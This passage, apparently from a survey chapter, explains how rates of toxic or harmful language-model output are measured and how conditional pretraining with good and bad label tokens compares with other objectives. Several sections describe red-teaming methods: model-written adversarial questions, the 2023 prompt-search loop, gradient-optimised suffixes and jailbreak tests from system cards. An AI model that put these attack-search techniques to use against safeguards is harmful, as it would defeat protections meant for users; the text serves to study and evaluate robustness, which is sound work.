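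Other researchers study rarer and simpler events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared ways to estimate how often a particular token is a model's most likely next token on random inputs. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) address the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 by breaking the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, six steps that each succeed one time in ten make an event with a probability of one in a million. The experiments used transformers with one to four layers and a single target token, a much simpler task than judging whether a paragraph is toxic.

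Forecasting is another option. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the chance $p_i$ that prompt i leads to a bad output. Over n prompts, the chance of at least one bad output is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A few prompts that are unusually likely to produce undesirable output often account for most of it, and a small test set may not include them. The researchers found that the highest chance of such output from any single prompt grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so they fit a curve to the ten highest chances in the test set and extend it. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The method assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the test prompts,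 which is not the case when an adversary searches for better prompts.

### Chat models

A chat model in use always receives a prompt, usually with formatting that marks the user's turn. Its later training hardly covered generating from the start token alone, so in that case it may well produce something like its pretraining text. Unprompted sampling is therefore a reasonable way to look for what the model retains from pretraining, such as memorised personal details, but a poor guide to how often users will see bad output.

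In *RealToxicityPrompts*, the chance that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 25 rose from 33% with no prompt to 48% with prompts that Perspective rated non-toxic. CTRL with the Wikipedia label was the least toxic model without a prompt, but it lost most of that advantage when given the same prompts, reaching 44%. These prompts were more likely to lead to toxic text than typical harmless ones, because *RealToxicityPrompts* took equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut them in half, so many of the harmless openings came from sentences that turned toxic later.

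Small changes in wording also affect the rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites changed the estimated chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If rewording can have this large an effect, we can't predict much about the rate for a real prompt from the rate for an empty one.

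For a chat model, the closest equivalent of the unprompted rate is the rate over ordinary users' non-adversarial prompts. Angell and colleagues leave measuring it to future work because such prompts so rarely lead to bad replies. Measuring it would also require different statistics, because unprompted texts are independent draws from one distribution, while replies to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. As a result, 4,096 replies to 100 prompts contain less information about the rate than 4,096 unprompted texts. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such grouping still gives unreliable confidence intervals when the dataset is small.

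## Measuring the rate under adversarial prompts

The rate under adversarial prompts depends on the attacker as well as the model, and tests differ in how the attacker chooses prompts, what access it has to the model and how many attempts it makes. Some tests use prompts that people collected before the model existed, while others search for new prompts that elicit undesirable output from the model being tested, sometimes using its weights.

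### Access and budget

| Test | Access to the model | Do the prompts depend on the model? | Example of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed difficult prompts | Sampling | No | 25 texts per prompt |
| Direct harmful requests | Sampling | No | One reply to each of several thousand requests |
| Prompts written by another model | Sampling | Only if the writer learns from the replies | 500,000 questions with one reply each |
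| Search without the weights | Repeated sampling and scoring | Yes | About 100,000 replies per search |
| Search with the weights | Weights | Yes | Limited mainly by computing power |

The tests get stronger down the table, though only roughly, since a good fixed prompt can beat a poor search.

The hardest part of *RealToxicityPrompts* is a typical fixed set of 1,225 prompts. Each prompt led all five ordinary models in the study to write at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9, but only 327 did the same with every detoxified version of GPT-2 that the researchers tried. Many of the difficult prompts are toxic themselves. The harmless ones tend to contain an opening quotation mark or the first words of a stock phrase. The researchers chose the prompts by their effect on models from 2018 to 2020, so the set probably remains difficult for models with similar training text, but it won't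 contain the prompts that a newer model handles worst.

AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are lists of harmful requests for chat models. JailbreakBench also includes harmless requests on similar subjects, which help an evaluator notice a model that resists attacks by refusing everything. The plain lists are a weak test of safety-trained models, because openly harmful requests are about the easiest kind for such models to recognise. They also suit base models poorly, because a base model may continue the request with more requests instead of answering it.

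Evaluators therefore mostly use these lists as goals for an attack. For the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI ran thousands of harmful queries in their plain form, then again with a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's refusals) in the user's message, and again with a jailbreak in the system message, where a developer's instructions normally go. Because the queries stay the same, any difference in the answer rate comes from the jailbreak.

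This design is uninformative when every rate is close to zero. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports answer rates of 0.00 for plain requests, 0.00 with user jailbreaks, and 0.00 or 0.01 with system jailbreaks, depending on whether the model reasons before answering. These results could mean that the model is robust, or that the jailbreaks were too familiar to challenge it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes reusing the plain refusal test from the Grok 4 card, alongside a separate test of adversarial robustness. Reusing a test keeps results comparable over time, but the test can't show further improvement once the rate is zero.

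### Prompts written by another model

Writing adversarial prompts by hand is slow, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated it in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used two copies of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. One copy wrote questions, and the other, prompted to act as a chatbot, answered them. A classifier then labeled each answer as offensive or not. The method needs only the chatbot's replies, so it works on a model whose weights are secret.

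The researchers first gave the writing model a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions and sampled 500,000 of them. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 (3.7%). Next, they included five of these questions as examples in the writing model's prompt, favouring ones that had produced offensive replies. This raised the rate of offensive replies, and the questions stayed about as varied. Fine-tuning the writing model on the questions that had produced offensive replies gave a similar rate but less varied questions.

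Reinforcement learning raised the rate most. It rewarded the writer for questions that drew offensive replies and penalised it for moving too far from the way it wrote at the start. With q for the writer's distribution over questions and $q_0$ for its starting distribution, the training in essence maximised

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}[\text{reward}(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from $q_0$. Without the second term, the writer could settle on a single question and repeat it. With α at 0.3, the lowest value in the experiment, the chatbot gave offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as a set that paid people had written to provoke chatbots.

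Both 3.7% and 40% are correct rates for the same chatbot. An attacker who only wants one offensive reply would choose the 40% method. A developer looking for weaknesses to fix may learn more from the 18,444 varied failures behind the 3.7% rate, because most of the failures found by the 40% method could disappear once the chatbot handled one type of question better.

The model-written questions were also less often offensive themselves. Of the human questions, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the one-line prompt and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. A chatbot that had learned only to be careful with rude users could therefore do well on the human questions but badly on the model-written ones.

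Perez and colleagues don't claim that the method finds every failure. The model that writes the questions inherits biases from its training data and may rarely produce questions on some subjects, and the classifier can miss offensive replies. A search that finds nothing is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of question it covered.

### The 2023 search loop

Korbak and colleagues turned the few-shot version of this method into a search that starts afresh against each model they trained. They began with a pool of prompts, taken from the challenging part of *RealToxicityPrompts* for toxicity and written by hand for personal information and code. They then repeated these steps for ten rounds:

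1. Sample 512 completions of each new prompt, score them, and record their mean as the prompt's score.
2. Draw four prompts from the pool, favouring those with high scores.
3. Show the four to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and have it write 20 more prompts likely to cause the same failure. Add these to the pool.

The search needs no access to the model's weights. If $u_i$ is the score of prompt i, the chance of drawing it in the second step is

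$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(u_i/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\beta)}.$$

The number β controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. For toxicity, the researchers set it to 0.1. A prompt that scores 0.30 is then $e^{(0.30-0.10)/0.1}=e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.10. Lower-scoring prompts are still drawn sometimes, which keeps some variety in the examples that InstructGPT gets.

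For personal information and code, β was 0.001, because those scores count matches per character and are usually much smaller. A gap of 0.002 then has the same effect as a gap of 0.2 does for toxicity. But when two prompts in the pool have scores that differ by 0.01, the better one is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. The search then mostly produces imitations of its best few prompts, so it improves one trick efficiently but is poor at discovering others.

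Each trial generates 102,400 completions from ten rounds of 20 prompts, with 512 completions per prompt, plus those for the starting pool. The researchers ran ten separate trials for every model and task, so each result is based on about a million completions, 250 times as many as the 4,096 texts used for each unprompted rate. They report the mean and standard deviation over the ten trials. The standard deviation reflects chance variation in the search but not the variation that would come from training the same model again.

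The researchers scored the prompt and completion together for code, but only the completion for the other tasks. An adversary could therefore raise the code score by putting badly styled code in the prompt. If a 100-character prompt contains 20 style violations and the model adds 100 characters with none, the score is 0.1 violations per character, so the code results are a less direct measure of the model's behaviour under attack than the results for the other tasks.

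The researchers also chose the number of examples and the number of new prompts per round to maximise the conventionally trained model's score, then used the same settings against the other models, including the conditionally trained one. Settings tuned for each model might have found prompts that raised the other models' scores further, so the comparison probably favours those models somewhat.

### Pool averages and best prompts

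The main result for each model is the average score of all the prompts in its pool. This average includes the starting prompts and every failed attempt by InstructGPT, so it understates what an adversary could do by reusing the best prompt. It also changes slowly. If a starting pool of 100 prompts averages 0.10 and every new prompt scores 0.30, the pool average is 0.13 after one round and 0.23 after ten, rising every round even though the new prompts don't improve.

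Korbak and colleagues also tracked the average score of each round's prompts alone, which shows more directly whether the search is still improving. Their remaining measures were the scores of the best prompt in the pool and the best prompt from each round.

The best prompt's score is closest to the worst case, since an attacker can use that prompt every time. It is a noisier measure and is biased upwards, because the search picks whichever prompt happened to score highest. If 200 prompts all had a true average of 0.10, with each completion scoring either 0 or 1, the highest measured average after 512 completions per prompt would be about 0.14. An evaluator can remove this bias by scoring the winning prompt on fresh completions.

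One model can also be more robust than another on average across adversarial prompts but less robust against the most effective one, as appears to be the case for personal information in the 2023 results. A model might resist most prompts but have one serious weakness.

### Attack success rate and repeated tries

Evaluators who test chat models usually report the attack success rate, which can be a share of attempts or a share of requests. The two can differ widely. If an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 5%. The success rate per request is also 5% if all 50 successes come from the same five requests, but it is 50% if they come from 50 different requests.

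The formula for the chance of at least one bad text in a batch, $1-(1-p)^k$, also gives the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attacks succeeds. If each attack has a 5% chance of success, this is about 40% for ten attacks and more than 99% for 100, so the model offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

Real requests differ in difficulty. If 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 5% both per try and within ten tries. For attempts that only resample replies, the formula gives the highest possible rate for a given average p, and differences between requests lower the actual rate. This limit doesn't hold for an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

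OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a pass rate for conversations with an automated attacker. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attempts, so the pass rate cannot rise as n grows. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, OpenAI instead averages over single queries and reports an improvement from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, this small per-query improvement would raise the chance of resisting 100 attempts in a row from about 2% to about 81%.

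Judge errors add up over repeated attempts, and they can also change comparisons between models. When OpenAI compared its models with Anthropic's, the Claude models matched OpenAI's o3 in one jailbreak scenario once OpenAI accounted for the automatic judge's errors.

### Comparing models that face different prompts

A search that adapts to each model produces different prompts for each, so after ten rounds the averages for models A and B are taken over different pools of prompts. A difference between the averages could come from the models, from the prompts that the search happened to find, or from how well the search suited each model. Running several trials reduces only the effect of chance on which prompts the search finds.

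The 2023 selection rule also seems to make the search weaker against robust models, because the odds between two prompts depend on the difference in their scores, not the ratio. With β at 0.1, a prompt that scores 0.50 is about 55 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.10. Against a model ten times as robust, the same prompts might score 0.05 and 0.01, and the better one would be only about 1.5 times as likely to be drawn. InstructGPT then gets examples that are close to random. Part of the gap between the two models' final averages could therefore come from the weaker search. Setting β for each model according to the spread of its scores would make the searches more equal.

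Fixed prompts avoid this problem because every model is tested on the same prompts. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used a fixed set of challenging prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. One training method that had done unusually well against the search also did well on these prompts, so its earlier result wasn't just a failure of the search.

It would also help to test every model on the prompts found against every other model. If the prompts found against model A also work on model B, but the search against B found nothing comparable, then B is less robust than that search suggests. If B resists them, that is better evidence of a real difference between the models, although it doesn't rule out prompts that nobody has found. An evaluator would do best to report both the shared test, to compare models, and the separate searches, to estimate how bad each model can get.

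### Adapting the attack to the defence

An attacker with access to the weights can calculate how changing the prompt would alter the probability of a chosen reply. A common attack of this kind appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and optimises the string to make a compliant opening more likely. Perez and colleagues note that strings from earlier gradient-based searches often look arbitrary or unintelligible, which makes them poor examples of what ordinary users would type. They still matter for security because an attacker's prompt doesn't need to look natural.

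A string optimised against an ordinary model can fail against a conditionally trained one for reasons that have little to do with robustness, because the attacker optimised it using probabilities calculated without the control token. A fair test would repeat the optimisation with the good token in place, the bad token blocked and any other part of the defence switched on. The same concern applies to the optimised suffixes that researchers have tried on models trained with harm tags.

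Research on attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026 has generally moved towards testing defences against attacks designed to defeat them. The reasoning comes from computer security, where developers publish or sell their defences and attackers study them, so the attack that matters is the one designed after the defence. A low success rate for an older attack shows that the defence stops that attack, but is weak evidence that it will stop the next one.

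The 2023 loop is only partly adaptive. It scores prompts on the target model with the good token in place and the bad token blocked, so the scores can show which prompts get past the label. But the instruction to InstructGPT is the same for every training method and doesn't mention labels. A person who knew about the label could look specifically for text that overrides it, which the loop would find only by chance.

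OpenAI used both fixed and adaptive tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The fixed prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. This is partly why those models do badly on the set, so a newer model's better score exaggerates the improvement. To see whether Astra's robustness extended beyond the attacks in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. In the adaptive test, automated attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI had held these attackers out of training too, and found that Astra did better against them than earlier models did. This is stronger evidence than the fixed test provides, but these attackers still differ from a person who studies Astra's defences and designs an attack for them.

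Interpreting a search's final score also requires knowing how much effort went into the search. If the score is still rising over successive rounds, the search hasn't reached its limit, and the final value understates what a longer search would find by an unknown amount. A pool average can rise even when the latest prompts are no better than the previous ones, as in the example with a constant 0.30.

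A flat curve is harder to interpret. There may be no worse prompts to find, InstructGPT may be stuck producing variations on one idea, or the score may already be near its maximum, as with the toxicity prompts that scored 0.96 against the conventionally trained model. To tell these apart, an evaluator could restart from different prompts, use a stronger model to write the prompts, or switch to a search that uses the target model's weights. If several very different searches all level off at a similar low score, the model is more likely to be robust, though this is never certain.

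The compute used for adversarial testing has grown enormously since 2023. The early loop sampled about a million short completions from a model with 124 million parameters, which takes little compute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many requests. That search also had to get past classifiers and other safeguards outside the model, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable. Still, ten rounds of few-shot prompting is a weak attack by current standards, and a model that passed it could easily fail a modern test.

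### What system cards report

A system card describes a developer's safety tests of a model at release. The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes a forecast for ordinary use that comes unusually close to a natural rate of undesirable output. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow the company to use their data, removed the last reply, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, write a new one. An automatic grader then labelled the new replies. OpenAI forecast that 0.07% of replies would break its rules on sexual content, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and that about 0.0086% would break its rules on harassment.

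OpenAI also tested Sol on difficult conversations, built around cases in which its earlier models had given poor replies. On the sexual-content part of this set, 94.8% of Sol's replies were acceptable. The remaining 5.2% is about 74 times the rate forecast for ordinary use. OpenAI drew these prompts from real use and did not optimise them against Sol, so they are difficult rather than adversarial.

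For sexual content, the two measures even moved in opposite directions. Sol's forecast violation rate in ordinary use was 40% higher than GPT-5.5's, but its failure rate on the difficult set was slightly lower, at 5.2% compared with 5.6%. Both differences are uncertain. The decrease is small enough to be chance. OpenAI found the increase statistically significant, but at a lenient 10% level and without correcting for the number of categories it tested. At that level, about one in ten categories with no real change might appear significant by chance. OpenAI also warns that the grader's labels may be imprecise for rare violations. A false-alarm rate of a few in 10,000 could account for much of a 0.07% total.

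OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports jailbreak results for the same model, Sol. On a set of adversarial requests for help with cyberattacks, Sol refused 59% and didn't refuse the other 41%. Astra refused 91.5%. We can't divide 41% by 0.07% to get the effect of an adversary, because the two figures cover different subjects and were scored differently.

A reported rate also depends on which parts of the product the developer tests. OpenAI ran its difficult-prompt and jailbreak tests on the models without the classifiers that protect the public version. This is better for studying training, because a classifier can hide a change in the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports separate results for single harmful requests, harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and multi-turn conversations. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests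 somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations and rarely refused harmless requests. In tests on Anthropic's own website, the safety instructions there improved its handling of both single and multi-turn harmful requests. Users of the website would therefore see a lower rate than a test of the model alone suggests, even though the weights are the same.

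## Training on text labelled good or bad

Conditional training changes the text that a model learns from, but the network, loss and optimiser can stay the same as in ordinary pretraining.

### The procedure

Korbak and colleagues trained and used their models as follows:

1. Split every document into segments, which are sentences for prose and lines for code.
2. Score each segment with the scorer for the task.
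3. Put the good token in front of a segment if its score passes a threshold, and the bad token if it doesn't. Leave about 1% of segments, chosen at random, without either.
4. Train the model to predict each next token of the resulting text, including the control tokens.
5. To generate, start the text with the good token and give the bad token zero probability from then on.

Each model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens.

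| Task | Training text | Segment | Condition for the good token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Sentence | Toxicity score of 0.00056 or less |
| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Sentence | No matches |
| Code style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | Line | No style violations |

The paper gives a segment the good token if its reward R is at least a threshold t. The reward is the misalignment score with its sign reversed, so a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.93 has a reward of −0.93. The toxicity threshold is printed as a positive 0.00056, which would give every sentence the bad token, since no reward can be above zero. It makes sense as a limit on the toxicity score, or equivalently as t = −0.00056, and the table uses that interpretation.

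The threshold is very strict. A sentence gets the bad token even if Detoxify gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, so the text labelled bad probably includes plenty of harmless sentences, and "good" means something like "among the cleanest text". The researchers chose the threshold by training models with several values and comparing their misalignment scores and how far their distributions over text were from GPT-3's, a rough measure of capability.

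Leaving 1% of segments unlabelled slightly improved the capability measure and hardly affected misalignment. The researchers guess that this helped because text written by GPT-3 has no labels, so it differs from training data in which every sentence has one. In the unprompted tests on prose, the model's own output also lacked labels after the first sentence.

Most of the extra computation goes into scoring the training text. Korbak and colleagues consider this amount small, because a scorer can be much smaller than the model being trained. In their toxicity experiment, however, the scorer, Detoxify, was about as large as the model. Running a network over text takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring must have added about a third to the computation. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same scorer would add less than a tenth of a percent. Developers may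 not need to label all the text, either. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2 team got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### A three-sentence example

If $x^i$ is the i-th segment of a document and $c^i$ is its control token, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x)=\log\pi(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log\pi(c^i\mid c^{<i},x^{<i})+\log\pi(x^i\mid c^{\le i},x^{<i})\Big].$$

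Suppose someone posts a three-sentence complaint about a bus. The first sentence, about the bus being late, has a toxicity score of 0.0004. The second, which insults the driver, scores 0.93. The third, about the writer walking home, scores 0.0003. The model then trains on the post with a good token before the first and third sentences and a bad token before the second.

Earlier work mostly gave each document a single label, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each segment worked substantially better. The example suggests why. The post's average score is 0.31, so a single label would mark the whole post as bad, and the model would learn to associate two harmless sentences with the bad token.

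The labels barely change how hard the text is to predict. Suppose the second sentence of a text has a 5% chance of being bad, and the first word of an insult has a probability of 0.2 after the bad token and 0.0001 after the good one. An ordinary model should give the word a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 0.0101, for a loss of 4.60. A conditionally trained model has a loss of 3.00 on the bad token and 1.61 on the word, for a total of 4.61. It has learned just as much about the text, but nearly all of its uncertainty about whether an insult is coming is now in its prediction of the label token, which the developer can choose.

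### Earlier models trained with labels

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained the source-labelled model of that name on 140 gigabytes of text. The codes at the start of its training sequences named sources such as Wikipedia, a Reddit forum or Amazon reviews. The objective was the ordinary one with the code c added to everything the model conditions on:

$$\log p(x\mid c)=\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c).$$

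The model continued the same opening about a knife as a horror story when given one code and as a satisfied customer's review when given another. Review ratings also worked as codes, and they are close to good or bad labels. The model wrote praise after a rating of 5 and complaints after a rating of 1.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the idea to video games and simulated robots. The model trains on recordings of play, with the total reward the player went on to collect inserted before each state and action. At test time, the researchers set a high target for total reward, let the model choose an action, subtract the reward it earns from the target, and repeat. In a small demonstration, a model trained only on random walks through a graph found the shortest paths when they set the target to the highest total reward.

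The same network was also trained without the reward labels on four Atari games, to measure their effect. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the labels raised the average score from 139 to 268 on Breakout and from 85 to 106 on Pong, but made little difference on Qbert and Seaquest. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the Breakout scores varied widely between runs.

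A decision transformer's label is a number, so its user can ask for a higher return than any in the training data. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the target above the highest return theoretically possible. If the only labels are a "good" token and a "bad" token, the developer can't ask for text better than the "good" label describes, and can only set a stricter threshold for that label before training.

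### Why fixing the label should help

The weighted sum that Castillo and colleagues wrote for Wikipedia and Reddit works equally well for a good source and a bad one. If b(c) is the model's belief that context c comes from the bad source, the chance of undesirable text is

$$P(\text{undesirable}\mid c)=b(c)\,P(\text{undesirable}\mid c,\text{bad})+\big(1-b(c)\big)\,P(\text{undesirable}\mid c,\text{good}).$$

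Suppose that undesirable text has a probability of 0.4 under the bad source and 0.001 under the good one, and that an adversarial prompt raises the model's belief in the bad source from 3% to 80%:

| Context | Belief in the bad source | Ordinary model | Model given the good token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening | 3% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial prompt | 80% | 32% | 0.1% |

The adversarial prompt makes the ordinary model about 25 times as likely to produce undesirable text. It has no effect on the model trained on labelled text, because the good token sets b to zero.

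A large change in belief doesn't take much text. By Bayes' rule, going from 3% to 80% requires a prompt that is about 130 times as likely under the bad source as under the good one. Ten tokens that are each 1.6 times as likely under the bad source would come close. Keskar and colleagues calculated such beliefs for CTRL, using the formula

$$p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

with the same prior p(c) for every source. For the sentence "Global warming is a lie.", the most likely source was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Without the full stop, it was a forum for simple explanations.

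In this idealised model, the good token cuts the rate of undesirable output 13-fold after the neutral opening and 320-fold after the adversarial prompt. Korbak and colleagues measured reductions of no more than about tenfold under attack, so at least one of the idealised model's assumptions must be wrong.

### Why the label can fail under attack

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the probability of undesirable text under the good source stays at 0.001. The model given the good token predicts from both the token and the prompt, so the prompt can still raise that probability. If a toxic prompt raised it from 0.001 to 0.05, the rate would rise fiftyfold with the same label. With the good token, the model would still produce undesirable text one-sixth as often as the ordinary model, a reduction much closer to the measured results.

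Training gives the model little guidance about toxic prompts that follow the good token. In his thesis, Korbak describes conditional training as approximating

$$p(x\mid \text{good})\propto p(x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x),$$

where p(x) is the distribution of web text and p(good | x) is the scorer's verdict. This works well when the model writes all of x, because it can simply avoid texts that the scorer would reject. But if an adversary has written the first half of a sentence and that half is already toxic, the scorer would reject the sentence whatever came next. Then p(good | x) is close to zero for every continuation, and the formula gives almost no reason to prefer one over another.

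In training, the model sees few examples of toxic text after a good token. They occur when the scorer missed the toxic text or when it belongs to the 1% of sentences left unlabelled, and the text usually stays toxic until the sentence ends. These examples could teach the model to continue toxic text once it has started, even after a good token. Many of the toxicity attacks exploited this, because they started from the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts.

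The label's effect can also end after one sentence. Because the researchers chose the unlabelled sentences at random, a missing label gives no information about what kind of sentence comes next. If the sampler blocks both control tokens, a model that fitted its training data perfectly would return to the weighted sum at the next sentence. If it assigns 80% probability to the bad source, the rate would again be 32%. This matters less in unprompted generation, because the text so far is usually clean and tends to be followed by more clean text.

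A developer can prevent the lapse by letting the model write new good tokens, as Korbak and colleagues did for code and seem to have done in the attacks. But the model can't add a new label until the sentence the adversary started has ended.

Some evidence suggests that a label can still work with an unfamiliar prompt. Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the code for Reddit's politics forum and an opening in French. They had found no such combination in the training data, yet the model continued with a political post in French. This is one selected example, and it is an easier case than a toxic prompt with a "good" label, because a text can be both French and political. A model given the toxic prompt has to follow either the prompt or the label, since its output can't be both toxic and good.

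### Four other ways to use the scores

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other objectives that use the same scores. Applied to the three sentences of the bus complaint, with the settings for toxicity, they work like this:

| Objective | Late bus (0.0004) | Insult (0.93) | Walk home (0.0003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Imitate | Imitate | Imitate |
| Conditional training | Imitate after good | Imitate after bad | Imitate after good |
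| Filtering | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Unlikelihood | Imitate | Avoid | Imitate |
| Reward-weighted regression | Imitate, weight 1.00 | Imitate, weight 0.39 | Imitate, weight 1.00 |
| Advantage-weighted regression, if the model expects a reward of −0.05 | Imitate, weight 1.05 | Imitate, weight 0.41 | Imitate, weight 1.05 |

**Filtering** keeps or discards whole documents according to their average reward:

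$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filt}}(x)=\begin{cases}\log\pi(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R(x^i)>t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For toxicity, the limit on a document's average sentence score was 0.00078. If one insult scored 0.93 and every other sentence scored 0.0004, any document with fewer than about 2,400 sentences would exceed the limit. The average document had only about 1,700 tokens, so a single clearly toxic sentence was nearly always enough to remove it. Filtering therefore also removes a great deal of harmless text.

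The researchers then repeated the remaining documents until the model had trained on 3.32 billion tokens. This probably made filtering look worse than it would have if they had replaced the discarded documents with new text, which was available in the larger collection they had drawn from.

In principle, filtering by sentence and conditional training have the same target. After a good token, a model that fitted its data perfectly would write exactly as if it had learned to imitate only the good sentences, each in its original context. Any advantage of labelling must therefore come from what the model learns from the bad sentences.

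Chen and colleagues tested for this advantage by comparing the decision transformer with models that imitated only the best-scoring part of their recordings. On one simulated walking task, the decision transformer scored 74.0, a model imitating the best quarter scored 80.9, and one imitating everything scored 77.3. On a hopping task, the decision transformer scored 67.6, slightly better than any filtered version. They concluded that filtering can do as well when data is plentiful, although finding the right share to keep meant testing several in the simulator. The case for labels is therefore strongest when good data is scarce.

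**Unlikelihood training** imitates the good segments and lowers the probability of every token in the bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x)=\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t}\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})+\alpha\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\ \sum_{j}\log\big(1-\pi(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\big).$$

The coefficient α sets the strength of the second term. It was 1 for toxicity and personal information and 0.01 for code.

The second term doesn't depend on which tokens gain the probability that the bad token loses. Suppose the bad token has a probability of 0.5, a sensible alternative has 0.3 and a nonsensical one has 0.01. If the bad token falls to 0.2 and the others share the difference in proportion, the sensible token rises to 0.48 and the nonsensical one to 0.016. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced the method to stop models from repeating themselves, and also trained the model on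 the correct next token at the same position. In the 2023 version, a bad segment has no correct token, so the model doesn't learn what to write instead. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) argues that even the original, token-by-token version can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens.

Unlikelihood training also penalises the harmless words in an insult, such as "the". With a toxicity threshold as low as 0.00078, it penalises whole sentences that nobody would object to. A strict threshold does much less harm in conditional training, because the model still learns to write such sentences after the bad token. But unlikelihood training directly trains the model to move away from toxic text halfway through a toxic sentence, which conditional training doesn't. This should help against toxic prompts, and it apparently did in the 2023 attacks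 on toxicity.

**Reward-weighted regression** imitates everything, but gives worse segments less weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x)=\sum_{i}\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})\,\exp\big(R(x^i)/\beta\big).$$

A smaller β makes the weights more unequal, and a very small β amounts to filtering by segment. For toxicity, β was 1, so even a sentence certain to be toxic keeps a weight of 0.37. If such sentences make up 3% of the corpus, they make up 1.1% after weighting. A model that fits the weighted text perfectly would therefore reduce toxicity by less than a factor of three.

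The weighting is even weaker for the other two tasks, where β was 10. A sentence with one piece of personal information in 50 characters has a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998. If the printed settings are correct, training with these weights is almost the same as ordinary training.

**Advantage-weighted regression** compares each segment's reward with a running estimate V of what that reward will be. The difference, A, is the advantage:

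$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x)=\alpha\sum_{i,j}\log\pi(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\,\exp\big(A(x^i_j)/\beta\big)-(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\big[V(x^i_j)-R(x^i)\big]^2,$$

$$A(x^i_j)=R(x^i)-V(x^i_j).$$

The second sum trains the estimate, which comes from an extra output layer on the same network. The coefficient α divides the weight between the two sums. For code, α was 0.05, so the text-prediction term got only 5% of the weight, which could well reduce the model's capability.

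If the estimate V depends only on the text before a token, subtracting it scales the weights of all the possible next tokens equally. This changes only how much each context counts in training, so a perfectly fitted model would make the same predictions with or without V at a given β. In the table, the insult's weight is 39% of the late-bus sentence's weight under both kinds of regression.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) designed the method for an agent that keeps acting and learning. In each round, the agent collects new experience and fits a new policy, giving more weight to actions that did better than expected, so small improvements can build up. If each round used only the newest data, a weight of 0.37 applied three times would compound to 0.05. A pretraining corpus is fixed, so the model benefits from the weighting only once.

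## What good and bad labels did to the two rates

Korbak and colleagues compared six training objectives on three tasks, for a total of 18 models. Conditional training did best overall and reduced performance only slightly on most tests of ability. However, it was much less effective against the strongest adversarial prompts the search found than against the average one.

### Results without a prompt

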